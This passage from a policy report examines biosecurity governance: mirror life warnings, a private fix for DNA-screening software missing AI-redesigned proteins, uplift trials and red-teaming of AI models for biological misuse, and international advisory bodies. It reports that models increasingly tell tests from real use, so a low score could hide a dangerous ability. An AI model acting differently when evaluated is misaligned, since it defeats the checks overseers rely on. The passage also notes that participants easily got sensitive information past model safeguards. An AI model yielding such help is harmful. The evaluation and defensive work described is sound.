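Governments and international bodies responded faster than they usually do. Much of the record comes from Ireland and GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter by biosecurity organisations.

| Date | Who | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Participants in a conference marking the legacy of Asilomar | Signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows that it would not pose severe risks |
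| 2025 | UNESCO's bioethics committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium |
| October 2025 | UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse |
| February 2026 | WHO | Warned that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm |
| March 2026 | UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Called for action such as a global forum to agree red lines |
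| First half of 2026 | NTI and a Chinese arms control association | Jointly stated that nobody should ever create mirror organisms |
| July 2026 | UK government | Committed itself to work on identifying and reducing the risks |
| July 2026 | US government | Included mirror organisms in its ban on funding high-risk research |

Only the American measure is a binding rule, and it applies to federal funding. Several private funders, including the Sloan Foundation, have also refused to pay for research leading to mirror microbes. In February 2026, Ireland found no sign of a moratorium by major scientific bodies. This disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who considers it uncontroversial to ban deliberate attempts to create such microbes.

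Two of the 38 authors write in Think Global Health that, as far as they know, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. That is a remarkable response to a voluntary warning. However, no laboratory was close to creating them, so scientists gave up only a distant goal.

The number of endorsements also exaggerates how many people have checked the argument independently. Some of the scientists behind the warning founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Smith leads and Coefficient Giving partly finances. The fund asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject. It also provides the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, and two of that group's four co-chairs, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the 2024 warning. WHO's document follows the *Science* article closely, sometimes almost word for word. Smith says the British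 government and a German expert committee also examined the case and broadly agreed. Their reviews are probably better evidence than another statement from people who already know each other.

Smith expected better answers to the main policy questions within about a year, but the details were still unsettled in 2026. As of June, the Carnegie group had not published its recommendations, and the scientists planned another meeting in Singapore for the autumn. Some of the defensive research they had asked for may be making progress. In November, Nield (2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror life in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*.

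A thorough analysis of mirror life came 32 years after the Purdue chemists' remark, but less than three years after Esvelt's conversation with Relman. The American funding rule followed 19 months after the analysis. If mirror life is at least ten years away, the warning came in time despite the late start.

### A private repair to DNA screening

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, were preparing for an AI safety workshop at the University of Washington. Working with David Baker, a protein designer at the university, they found that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders could miss some harmful proteins redesigned with AI.

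The researchers told an official almost immediately. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council came to the workshop, held up their paper and advised them not to distribute it. The researchers then worked with DNA suppliers and makers of screening software. James Diggans of the supplier Twist Bioscience was one of the final paper's 12 authors, and another supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, also took part. Computer security researchers often work the same way, telling a program's maker about a flaw and publishing it only after a fix is available.

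The companies updated their software, and in a second trial it caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to Donlon, writing for an engineering news site. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have worked, and the detection rate can't be used to estimate the chance of an attack. The update protects only the suppliers that install it, and AI design tools keep improving. Integrated DNA Technologies concluded that the industry would have to keep testing its software against new designs.

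*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025 without its most sensitive data and methods. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the withheld material. Researchers who want access must explain who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and biosecurity specialists review each request. The conditions are stricter for more hazardous material.

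The American biosecurity board had wanted similar restrictions for the two bird flu papers, but officials never found a workable way to impose them. This time a company and a non-profit organisation built the system. But scientists who doubt the results need permission from a private body before they can check them fully.

The whole process took 23 months from the first technical report, which Horvitz dates to 27 October 2023 in *The Paraphrase Project*. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* publicly described the cross-sector effort and its recommendations before the *Science* paper came out. Keeping quiet at first was reasonable, because a few companies could repair the weakness and publicity might have helped someone exploit it. But any supplier outside the group remained exposed without knowing it.

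### Four standing groups

Both cases began with a few individuals who happened to know the right people. Permanent groups now exist that could make such cooperation less dependent on luck.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) is an association of DNA makers, founded in 2009. Its members agree to follow a common protocol for checking both the sequences ordered and the customers who order them. They have long said that they account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

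IBBIS grew out of work at NTI and became independent in 2024. Besides controlling the data from the screening study, it develops standards and free screening software. The software helps small suppliers that can't afford to write their own.

NTI also runs the AIxBio Global Forum, where experts and policy-makers look for ways to make AI in biology safer. NTI developed its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* in association with the forum. The 43 signatories include an employee of the AI company Anthropic, a former prime minister of New Zealand, scientists from China, India and Nigeria, and Diggans. None lists a current post in a defence ministry or intelligence agency. The signatories warn that AI could help people make pathogens worse than natural ones, perhaps within a few years. Specific recommendations are left to a separate document. NTI's horizon scans are closer to a regular search for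 new risks.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members share information about dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their AI models and develop common practices for testing those models.

| Group | Members | Funding | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC | DNA makers | Member companies | Sets a protocol for its own members |
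| IBBIS | An independent staff with outside experts | Mainly philanthropy, including Sentinel Bio, with support from Microsoft for the controlled data | Publishes standards and software, and decides who may see the data |
| AIxBio Global Forum | Researchers, policy specialists and some company staff | NTI, which relies largely on donations | Makes recommendations |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Member companies | Organises information sharing and common practices |

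None of these groups can inspect an outsider, fine anyone or stop a product from going on sale. Competition law may also limit what rival companies can discuss. According to the GCBR newsletter, the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute, has recommended changes to antitrust policy so that AI companies can address biological risks.

The field is also small. Five of the forum statement's signatories had signed the mirror life warning, and two others had co-written the screening paper. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund, supports work at both NTI and IBBIS, and its representative also signed the statement. People who know each other can share a worrying result quickly and in confidence, but they may also read the same papers and overlook the same things.

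### Failures are harder to find

Most of what outsiders know about these two cases comes from participants, who had good reasons to tell the story. A scientist whose warning led nowhere is less likely to attract a magazine feature, and a group that is still keeping a dangerous finding secret cannot publicise it. The cases show that private action can work, but not how often it does, because nobody has counted the attempts. The two successes could have come from three attempts or from 20.

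Even so, some failures are clear. A warning about mirror life was published in 1992, but scientists did not follow it up for about 27 years, and in the meantime several public funders paid for work in the dangerous direction. The IGSC had been setting screening rules for 14 years when Microsoft, which doesn't sell DNA, found the weakness, though AI tools that could expose it were still new.

A simpler test in 2023 had an even worse result. Members of Esvelt's laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers to see whether they would object, and 36 sent them. The US government had by then been recommending voluntary screening for 13 years.

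Even at Asilomar, the usual model for scientists governing themselves, the threat of lawsuits may have motivated participants as much as conscience did. Luis Campos, a historian of science, told Ornes that they began setting guidelines only after lawyers raised the subject of liability for laboratory leaks.

### Can volunteers restrain outsiders?

The main objection to voluntary groups is that they restrain the people who least need restraining. If suppliers with 80 per cent of capacity screen properly, they check about 80 per cent of ordinary business. But someone who wants to avoid a check will look for a supplier in the other 20 per cent, so screening may give almost no protection against that person. Similarly, a scientist's promise not to build a mirror cell does not bind a military laboratory.

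Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that scientists and officials often favour self-regulation at first. After RAND took them through scenarios such as a state seeking a new biological weapon, many decided existing measures were not enough.

Defenders of voluntary action reply that outsiders often depend on insiders' work, so scientists can hinder people they have no authority over by choosing not to develop certain technologies. The mirror life report makes this argument in detail. Building a mirror bacterium would require many skilled scientists, a large budget and specialised materials over many years. If respectable laboratories refuse to develop the hardest components, a reckless group would have to develop them alone.

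This reply is persuasive for mirror life today, but it will weaken as methods improve. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that progress could lower the cost and widen the range of people able to try. The reply is already much weaker for ordinary synthetic DNA, since a customer refused by one supplier need only find another willing to sell.

Voluntary groups can also prepare the way for a law by showing that a rule is practical. DNA suppliers had screened orders for years before the White House required it for federally funded buyers. Suppliers also signed the June 2026 letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, as S.3741 would do.

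The same suppliers could help enforce a limit on mirror life. According to BBC Science Focus, one proposal would let companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but not a whole mirror genome or a large part of one. Adamala and colleagues also suggested monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks. Few companies have reason to sell long pieces of mirror DNA yet, so a legal limit would cost them less now than after they had customers for it.

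## Who tests AI systems for biological misuse, and who hears the results?

AI companies do most of the testing of their own models for biological misuse, with help from non-profits, contractors, academics and government institutes. The companies hear the results first, governments learn much of what they know through voluntary arrangements, and the public sees only some of the results. AI models now score higher than most virologists on written questions about laboratory work, but how much they help beginners do that work is less clear.

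Testing can detect a risk more directly than a horizon scan. A panel of experts can only estimate whether a new model would help a beginner grow cells, but a tester can give beginners the model and count how many succeed. The model's uplift is the difference between their results and those of beginners without it.

### From question sets to safeguards

Testing usually starts with sets of questions, because they are easy to run on every new model. SecureBio, an American non-profit, writes many of the sets on biology. OpenAI used 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio to test two models that it planned to let anyone download, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Keeping the questions private makes it less likely that the answers are in a model's training data.

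In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge whether its answers would work. They can find problems that no question set covers. But they may not be able to tell how much the model adds to what a determined person could find online.

Controlled trials address this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Amazon ran with the consultancy Nemesys Insights. People with little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used the model from the start. The other used only a search engine, though some of its members revised their plans with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The model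 sometimes gave expert-level instructions, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks. Red-teamers who saw only the instructions might have been more alarmed.

The company then decides what safeguards to add. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections partly because its own trials found that Claude 4 gave notable help with plans to acquire such weapons, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

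A common safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that checks conversations and blocks dangerous ones. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. It therefore advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

This sequence doesn't guarantee that a government hears the result. Bengio and colleagues find that most risk management by AI companies is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements.

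### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and published it in 2025. Its questions cover practical problems in virology experiments. In a typical question, cells might have died unexpectedly, and the test-taker has to pick which of several statements about the cause are true.

Zhang and colleagues describe a form of the test in which an answer counts as correct only if it identifies every true statement and no false ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each of five statements would therefore be right about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues.

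*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while the leading model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the virologists. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that an open model designed for programming scored about as well as the experts, though no better than other open models.

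A high score shows that a model can give good advice once somebody has described the problem properly. It doesn't show that a beginner would notice the problem, describe it accurately or have the skill to fix it. It also doesn't show that anyone could obtain the materials and complete a long project.

Scores are also hard to compare. OpenAI reports that humans averaged 40 per cent on its 350 questions, nearly double the VCT figure, presumably because the questions or the scoring differ. On another test in the same *Model Card*, about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists.

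Low scores used to be more useful than high ones because, as METR points out, a company could help rule out serious danger by showing that its model knew less than experts. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the scores no longer offer that reassurance. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a model with a low score could still have a dangerous ability that the test missed.

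### What happened when beginners used AI

Most of the public evidence on uplift comes from three trials: the one by Zhang and colleagues; Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues' *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025); and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). LLMs, or large language models, are the type of AI behind chatbots.

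| Trial | Participants | Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Make bacteria produce a harmless protein over three days | 1 of 5 finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Complete three core laboratory tasks over eight weeks | 5 of 76 finished (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Solve eight sets of biology problems on a computer | Comparison group | 4.16 times as accurate |

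The smallest trial took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, so the defence sector took part directly. The volunteers were employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and those in the AI group used OpenAI's o1. If AI had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would still occur about one time in four. Four of the five AI users had finished after a second attempt. The paper reports that three people in the other group had finished, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two.

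Specialists also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the success rates do not measure what people could do alone. The observations are more informative. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice often told people to press a red button on machines that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend studying where AI helps or fails instead of aiming for statistical significance. That would help a company design safeguards, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know how large the effect is.

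Forecasters tended to overestimate the success rates in the 153-person trial, which Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. Their tasks used a harmless stand-in to model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off.

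Only nine people finished all three core tasks, too few to estimate AI's effect on completion precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others (p = 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for significance). The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Modest help is therefore a fairer summary than no help, although both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model.

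Zhang and colleagues found much larger benefits for work on a computer. Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. AI models working alone often did better than novices using AI, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

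The ratio of 4.16 is an uncertain estimate of the benefit because only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and a few participants found some of the questions online. Still, the trials support Teran's spring 2026 summary that AI gave novices little help with hands-on lab work and substantial help with computational biology.

### Was the problem unskilled hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the weak results in the lab is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily learn from text. A beginner may read exactly how to handle a cell culture and still contaminate it.

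In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, presented evidence for another explanation. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the Active Site participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. They looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and then join them by hand.

Only 29 people in the AI group used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 completed the task. The success rate for the manual step could therefore be as high as 41 per cent (12 ÷ 29). The original figures implied a rate of 21 per cent (12 ÷ 56), so most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench. Those figures included everyone who had requested the correct pieces, but many participants had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

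The AI models often gave wrong advice about choosing the pieces, a step that required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This finding weakens the case that manual skill was the main barrier, but it doesn't show how many beginners would finish with a newer model. Some beginners who received bad advice might have failed at the lab work anyway.

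### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with the models of late 2026 by early December. Tests without human participants have had mixed results. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real points in laboratory research and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which reflected what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints helped enough to suggest that the agents had the knowledge but did not apply it.

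OpenAI has also begun to test skills that would matter more to an expert than to a beginner. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of these tests. In one, the model predicted which hypotheses would be supported by 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. In another, it had to invent new methods in computational biology. An outside firm, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, using harmless organisms. Academics and contractors thus supply material that a company could not easily produce on its own.

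Trials with people are too slow to keep up with new models. METR reports that developers launched four leading models while the Active Site trial was running. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The delay also affects policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) records a participant's observation, at a June 2025 meeting of over 50 specialists, that research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

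METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can organise such work. If a trial revealed a danger, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model that people use through its website, but not on an open-weight model, which people download and run themselves. The most thorough testing should therefore come before an open release.

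### What company safety teams control

A company's safety team has the best access to its models, including versions without safeguards, but it works for the organisation that wants to sell them. It generally chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides what to publish.

Before releasing its Beam model, the AI developer Reflection gave novices five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the study was too small to be statistically significant and had an extreme outlier, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help, which a study that small can't establish. Because every participant used an AI model, the study also couldn't measure the benefit over ordinary internet research. Reflection had begun laboratory trials for more capable models,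 but they were still at an early stage.

Other developers publish even less. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They note that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In that case, the second company's careful testing gives no protection.

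### Government institutes and their security links

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the closest thing to a cross-sector body that does its own testing for these risks. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff include researchers from universities and AI companies, and developers voluntarily give it access to models, sometimes before release. In February 2025, the government renamed it and announced that it would work more closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the national security agencies.

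AISI's chemical and biological team shares findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). This partly fills the gap between the UK's panel of outside experts and its security officials, since AISI deals with both companies and defence scientists. However, AISI is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

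The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, began as an AI safety institute in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations. It works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, which can judge whether a model's answer would help a real weapons programme.

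CAISI publishes little about biological misuse. Its 2025 public evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, covered general performance, computer security and political censorship.

Both institutes have good reason to withhold the questions, answers and methods that would help an attacker. But if they also withhold the results, outsiders cannot tell whether a company ignored a warning. Participants at the 2025 meeting suggested publishing general findings and sending sensitive details to selected people through protected channels. This seems practical, because the researchers in the Hong trial used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps and published their design, numbers and success rates.

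### Who receives the warnings in Washington?

A warning about a model is of little use if no official has the time and expertise to assess it. At the end of the Biden administration, a team of about 30 coordinated federal biosecurity work and advised top officials. After President Trump returned to office, his administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. The Jerusalem Post, relaying an August 2026 Washington Post investigation, adds that reorganisations broke up the sections dealing with biological threats at Homeland Security and in the national intelligence director's office.

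The administration has since restored some of this capacity. It reopened the White House pandemic office in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In August it was reportedly starting an initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. OpenAI has held several briefings on biological risks with the White House and about half a dozen agencies. It also hosted more than 50 government experts at a biodefence meeting in July 2025. Such briefings inform officials quickly, but the company chooses what to present, and officials need their own specialists to question it.

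On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Ruberry (2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will lead it with Clayton. The chairman's involvement could be useful because the commission enforces competition law, which may limit what rival developers can tell each other about risks.

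The Force's known members come from politics, intelligence and economic policy. It will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Universities and biologists are not on that list, and it is unclear how far the Force's remit extends to biology. Clayton could in principle combine company test results with intelligence about people who want biological weapons, but the Force would need scientists to interpret the test results.

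The same month, the UK announced its AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will use AI to strengthen defences against biological threats, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

### Biological AI tools built by academics

Arrangements between governments and large AI companies leave out many models designed specifically for biology. University groups build many of these models and often release them for anyone to use. These groups rarely have a safety team, and publishing a paper does not normally prompt a test for misuse.

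Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open. It found no relationship between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could get it, which suggests that developers were not generally keeping the riskier tools more private.

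Some developers take precautions. The team behind Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers then trained the model further on 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to make predictions about one of them. People who can modify a model may be able to undo this kind of safeguard.

Developers can also withhold part of a tool's code, data or method. AISI and SecureBio built ReproBAIT, a test of whether AI coding agents could recreate a tool from the limited information in a paper. AISI expects agents to get better at this, which would make withholding less effective. An academic group could not easily assess that risk alone, so ReproBAIT is a good example of what a public institute can add.

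These tools' abilities are also easy to exaggerate. In one well-known experiment, researchers used Evo models to design complete bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 of the designs worked. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a blog post by a writer with an academic background in bacteriophages, argues that the results were much less original than they sounded. The researchers had given the model extra training on close relatives of the virus they wanted it to imitate. The writer still wants such work to stop before the tools improve. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested.

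### How serious is the risk?

Sceptics can point out that an attack requires a series of steps to succeed. If there are five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent (0.5⁵). If AI raises the chance for one step to 90 per cent, the total rises only to about 6 per cent. The case of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo nerve gas attack, gives this argument some support, because the cult had money and trained scientists but failed to produce an effective biological weapon.

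The laboratory evidence also supports the sceptics, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models. METR concludes from the Active Site trial that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such tests fall short of measuring real-world risk.

Those who are more worried reply that AI may help with many steps at once. If it raised the chance of success at each of the five steps from 50 to 70 per cent, the chance of completing all five would be about 17 per cent (0.7⁵), more than five times as high as before. Aum's failure is also less reassuring if a model could have identified the cult's mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence.

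Automation could weaken that defence further. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) describes a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn ordinary requests into experiments with DNA. People still had to build and supply the lab and deal with some equipment failures. The work does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous there.

Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training could gain more from AI than novices, because they ask better questions and can spot bad answers. Trials with experts are harder to run, since there are fewer experts to recruit and success in new research is harder to define. A reassuring result from undergraduates is therefore weak evidence about the risk from a small team that includes a trained biologist.

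The sceptics have the better evidence about beginners in 2025. But the worried side has a strong reason to doubt that it applies to late 2026, because newer models no longer make some of the errors that held those beginners back. Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would help settle this part of the dispute. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy, and a trial the same size as the original would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise that large.

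## Can international organisations keep watch on new biology and AI?

International organisations can keep watch on chemical weapons, but only partly on new biology and AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a permanent board of scientific advisers since the late 1990s. The Biological Weapons Convention still has none, because any one of its nearly 190 member states can block the proposal. Other bodies do part of this work, but none has both knowledge from companies and defence and a clear route to a decision.

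The case for working internationally is that no country has all the evidence. The German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* points out that the relevant experts work in different sectors and countries. A national panel hears mostly from its own country's companies and intelligence agencies, and rival governments can dismiss its warnings as self-serving.

| Body | Mandate | Members | Access to industry and defence | Who can act on its advice |
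|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons advisory board | Science relevant to the chemical weapons ban | 25 individuals | Company and military experts join its working groups | The organisation's head, and member states, which can vote |
| Proposed biological weapons mechanism | Science relevant to the biological weapons ban | One expert per state, plus a committee of up to 25 | No reserved seats for either | Member states, by consensus |
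| World Health Organization (WHO) | Health, including responsible research | Experts it invites | Mostly scientists, funders and journals | Governments and laboratories, voluntarily |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Evidence on the effects of AI | 40 individuals | Non-military questions only | Governments, after a UN dialogue |
| Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator | Science over the next 5, 10 and 25 years | Researchers | No special access to defence | Anyone who finds it useful |
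| G7-led biological security group | Projects that reduce biological threats | Governments of the G7 and partners | Through member governments | Each member, with its own budget |
| US–China expert dialogue | Common ground on biosecurity and AI | Non-governmental experts | Informal contacts | Either government, if it chooses |

### The chemical weapons board

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its work overlaps with biology because the treaty covers toxins, such as ricin from castor beans. The treaty does not cover viruses or bacteria.

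The OPCW's Director-General chooses the 25 members of its Scientific Advisory Board from member states' nominees. They serve three-year terms, and no more than two in a row. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. An informal balance of regions and sexes on the board helps other countries accept its advice.

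According to OPCW (2025), ten external speakers briefed the board's 39th session on subjects such as biological research and detection. The Director-General's office also updated members on the OPCW's activities in Syria and Ukraine, so they learn about field work as well as published science.

The board sends its recommendations to the Director-General, who can change how the staff work but cannot change member states' treaty obligations without them. When the board published its five-yearly review of science in February 2023, the Director-General responded in writing the same day. Unlike the board, many national advisers have no right to a reply.

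Drugs that act on the brain are one of the clearest cases in which the board's advice helped to change treaty practice. In 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. The treaty allows police to use tear gas and similar agents, and governments disagreed about whether it also allowed these drugs. The board advised that the drugs do not fit the treaty's definition of riot control agents, whose effects must wear off soon after exposure.

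In December 2021, 19 years after the siege, member states decided by 85 votes to 10 that using such drugs as an aerosol for law enforcement is inconsistent with the treaty. The board deserves only part of the credit, because Australia, Switzerland and the United States had campaigned for the decision for years. The vote was possible because the OPCW can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. Under the rules of the Biological Weapons Convention, any one of the ten opponents could have blocked the decision.

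### What the board said about AI

For subjects that need more time or other expertise, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group under the board. The group on AI ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025 and published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March.

Its 15 members were unusually varied. Eight came from universities and four from organisations that sell technology, consulting or chemical information, including Google DeepMind and Accenture. Two worked for military institutions in Austria and South Korea, and one for a Chinese research academy. Only three sat on the main board. The group met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, held online meetings every two weeks for most of the year, and heard 26 presentations. The European Union and the United States paid for the work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. A national panel could hardly have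 assembled this group, especially with support from all three.

The group found that AI is speeding up the search for ways to make chemicals and helping to predict how toxic they are. It was particularly concerned about AI combined with automated laboratories. Inspectors and intelligence agencies often look for the specialists and equipment that a weapons programme needs. If a programme can use a remote laboratory and fewer skilled chemists, some of those signs may disappear.

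The OPCW working group made 16 recommendations. Seven are mainly about how the OPCW should use AI itself, for example to process states' declarations or to train inspectors in virtual reality. About five deal directly with spotting threats. One of these is for the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. Another is to draw up a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of questions to these tools or attempts to ask sensitive questions anonymously.

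The OPCW has limited access to the warning signs. Only the company that runs a platform can see its users' questions, and the OPCW has no power to demand them. It plans to make companies aware of the risk, encourage them to act, and help national authorities recognise misuse.

The board noticed AI early but was slow to give detailed advice. Its April 2018 review had a section on AI and big data, four years before the drug-discovery experiment with toxic molecules became public. The board advised the OPCW to keep assessing the subject, and in 2023 to monitor it closely. The detailed list came almost eight years after the 2018 review. The group also recommended hiring data scientists and software engineers, which suggests that the OPCW did not have enough of them to monitor the field properly.

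### The biological treaty's missing board

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors or a permanent organisation like the OPCW. A small UN office, the Implementation Support Unit, helps the treaty's members. The International Science Council (2025) reports that the treaty has relied on ad hoc panels and occasional papers from national delegations for scientific advice, and argues for a dedicated mechanism. Countries with few scientists would probably gain the most from one.

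Governments have proposed two basic designs, a small expert panel like the OPCW's and a group open to every state. The panel could work quickly and in technical detail, but the countries left out might distrust it. An open group would be easier for countries to accept but much harder to run.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) combines the two designs. In this version, which negotiators have since revised, the process would work as follows:

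1. The treaty's review conference, which normally meets every five years, chooses broad themes by consensus. Annual meetings of member states can add specific topics within them.
2. Each state may nominate one expert to a Review Group, which meets for four days a year and writes a general review.
3. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 of these experts meets for another six days a year and prepares its own report.
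4. Temporary groups with narrow tasks provide further expertise where necessary.

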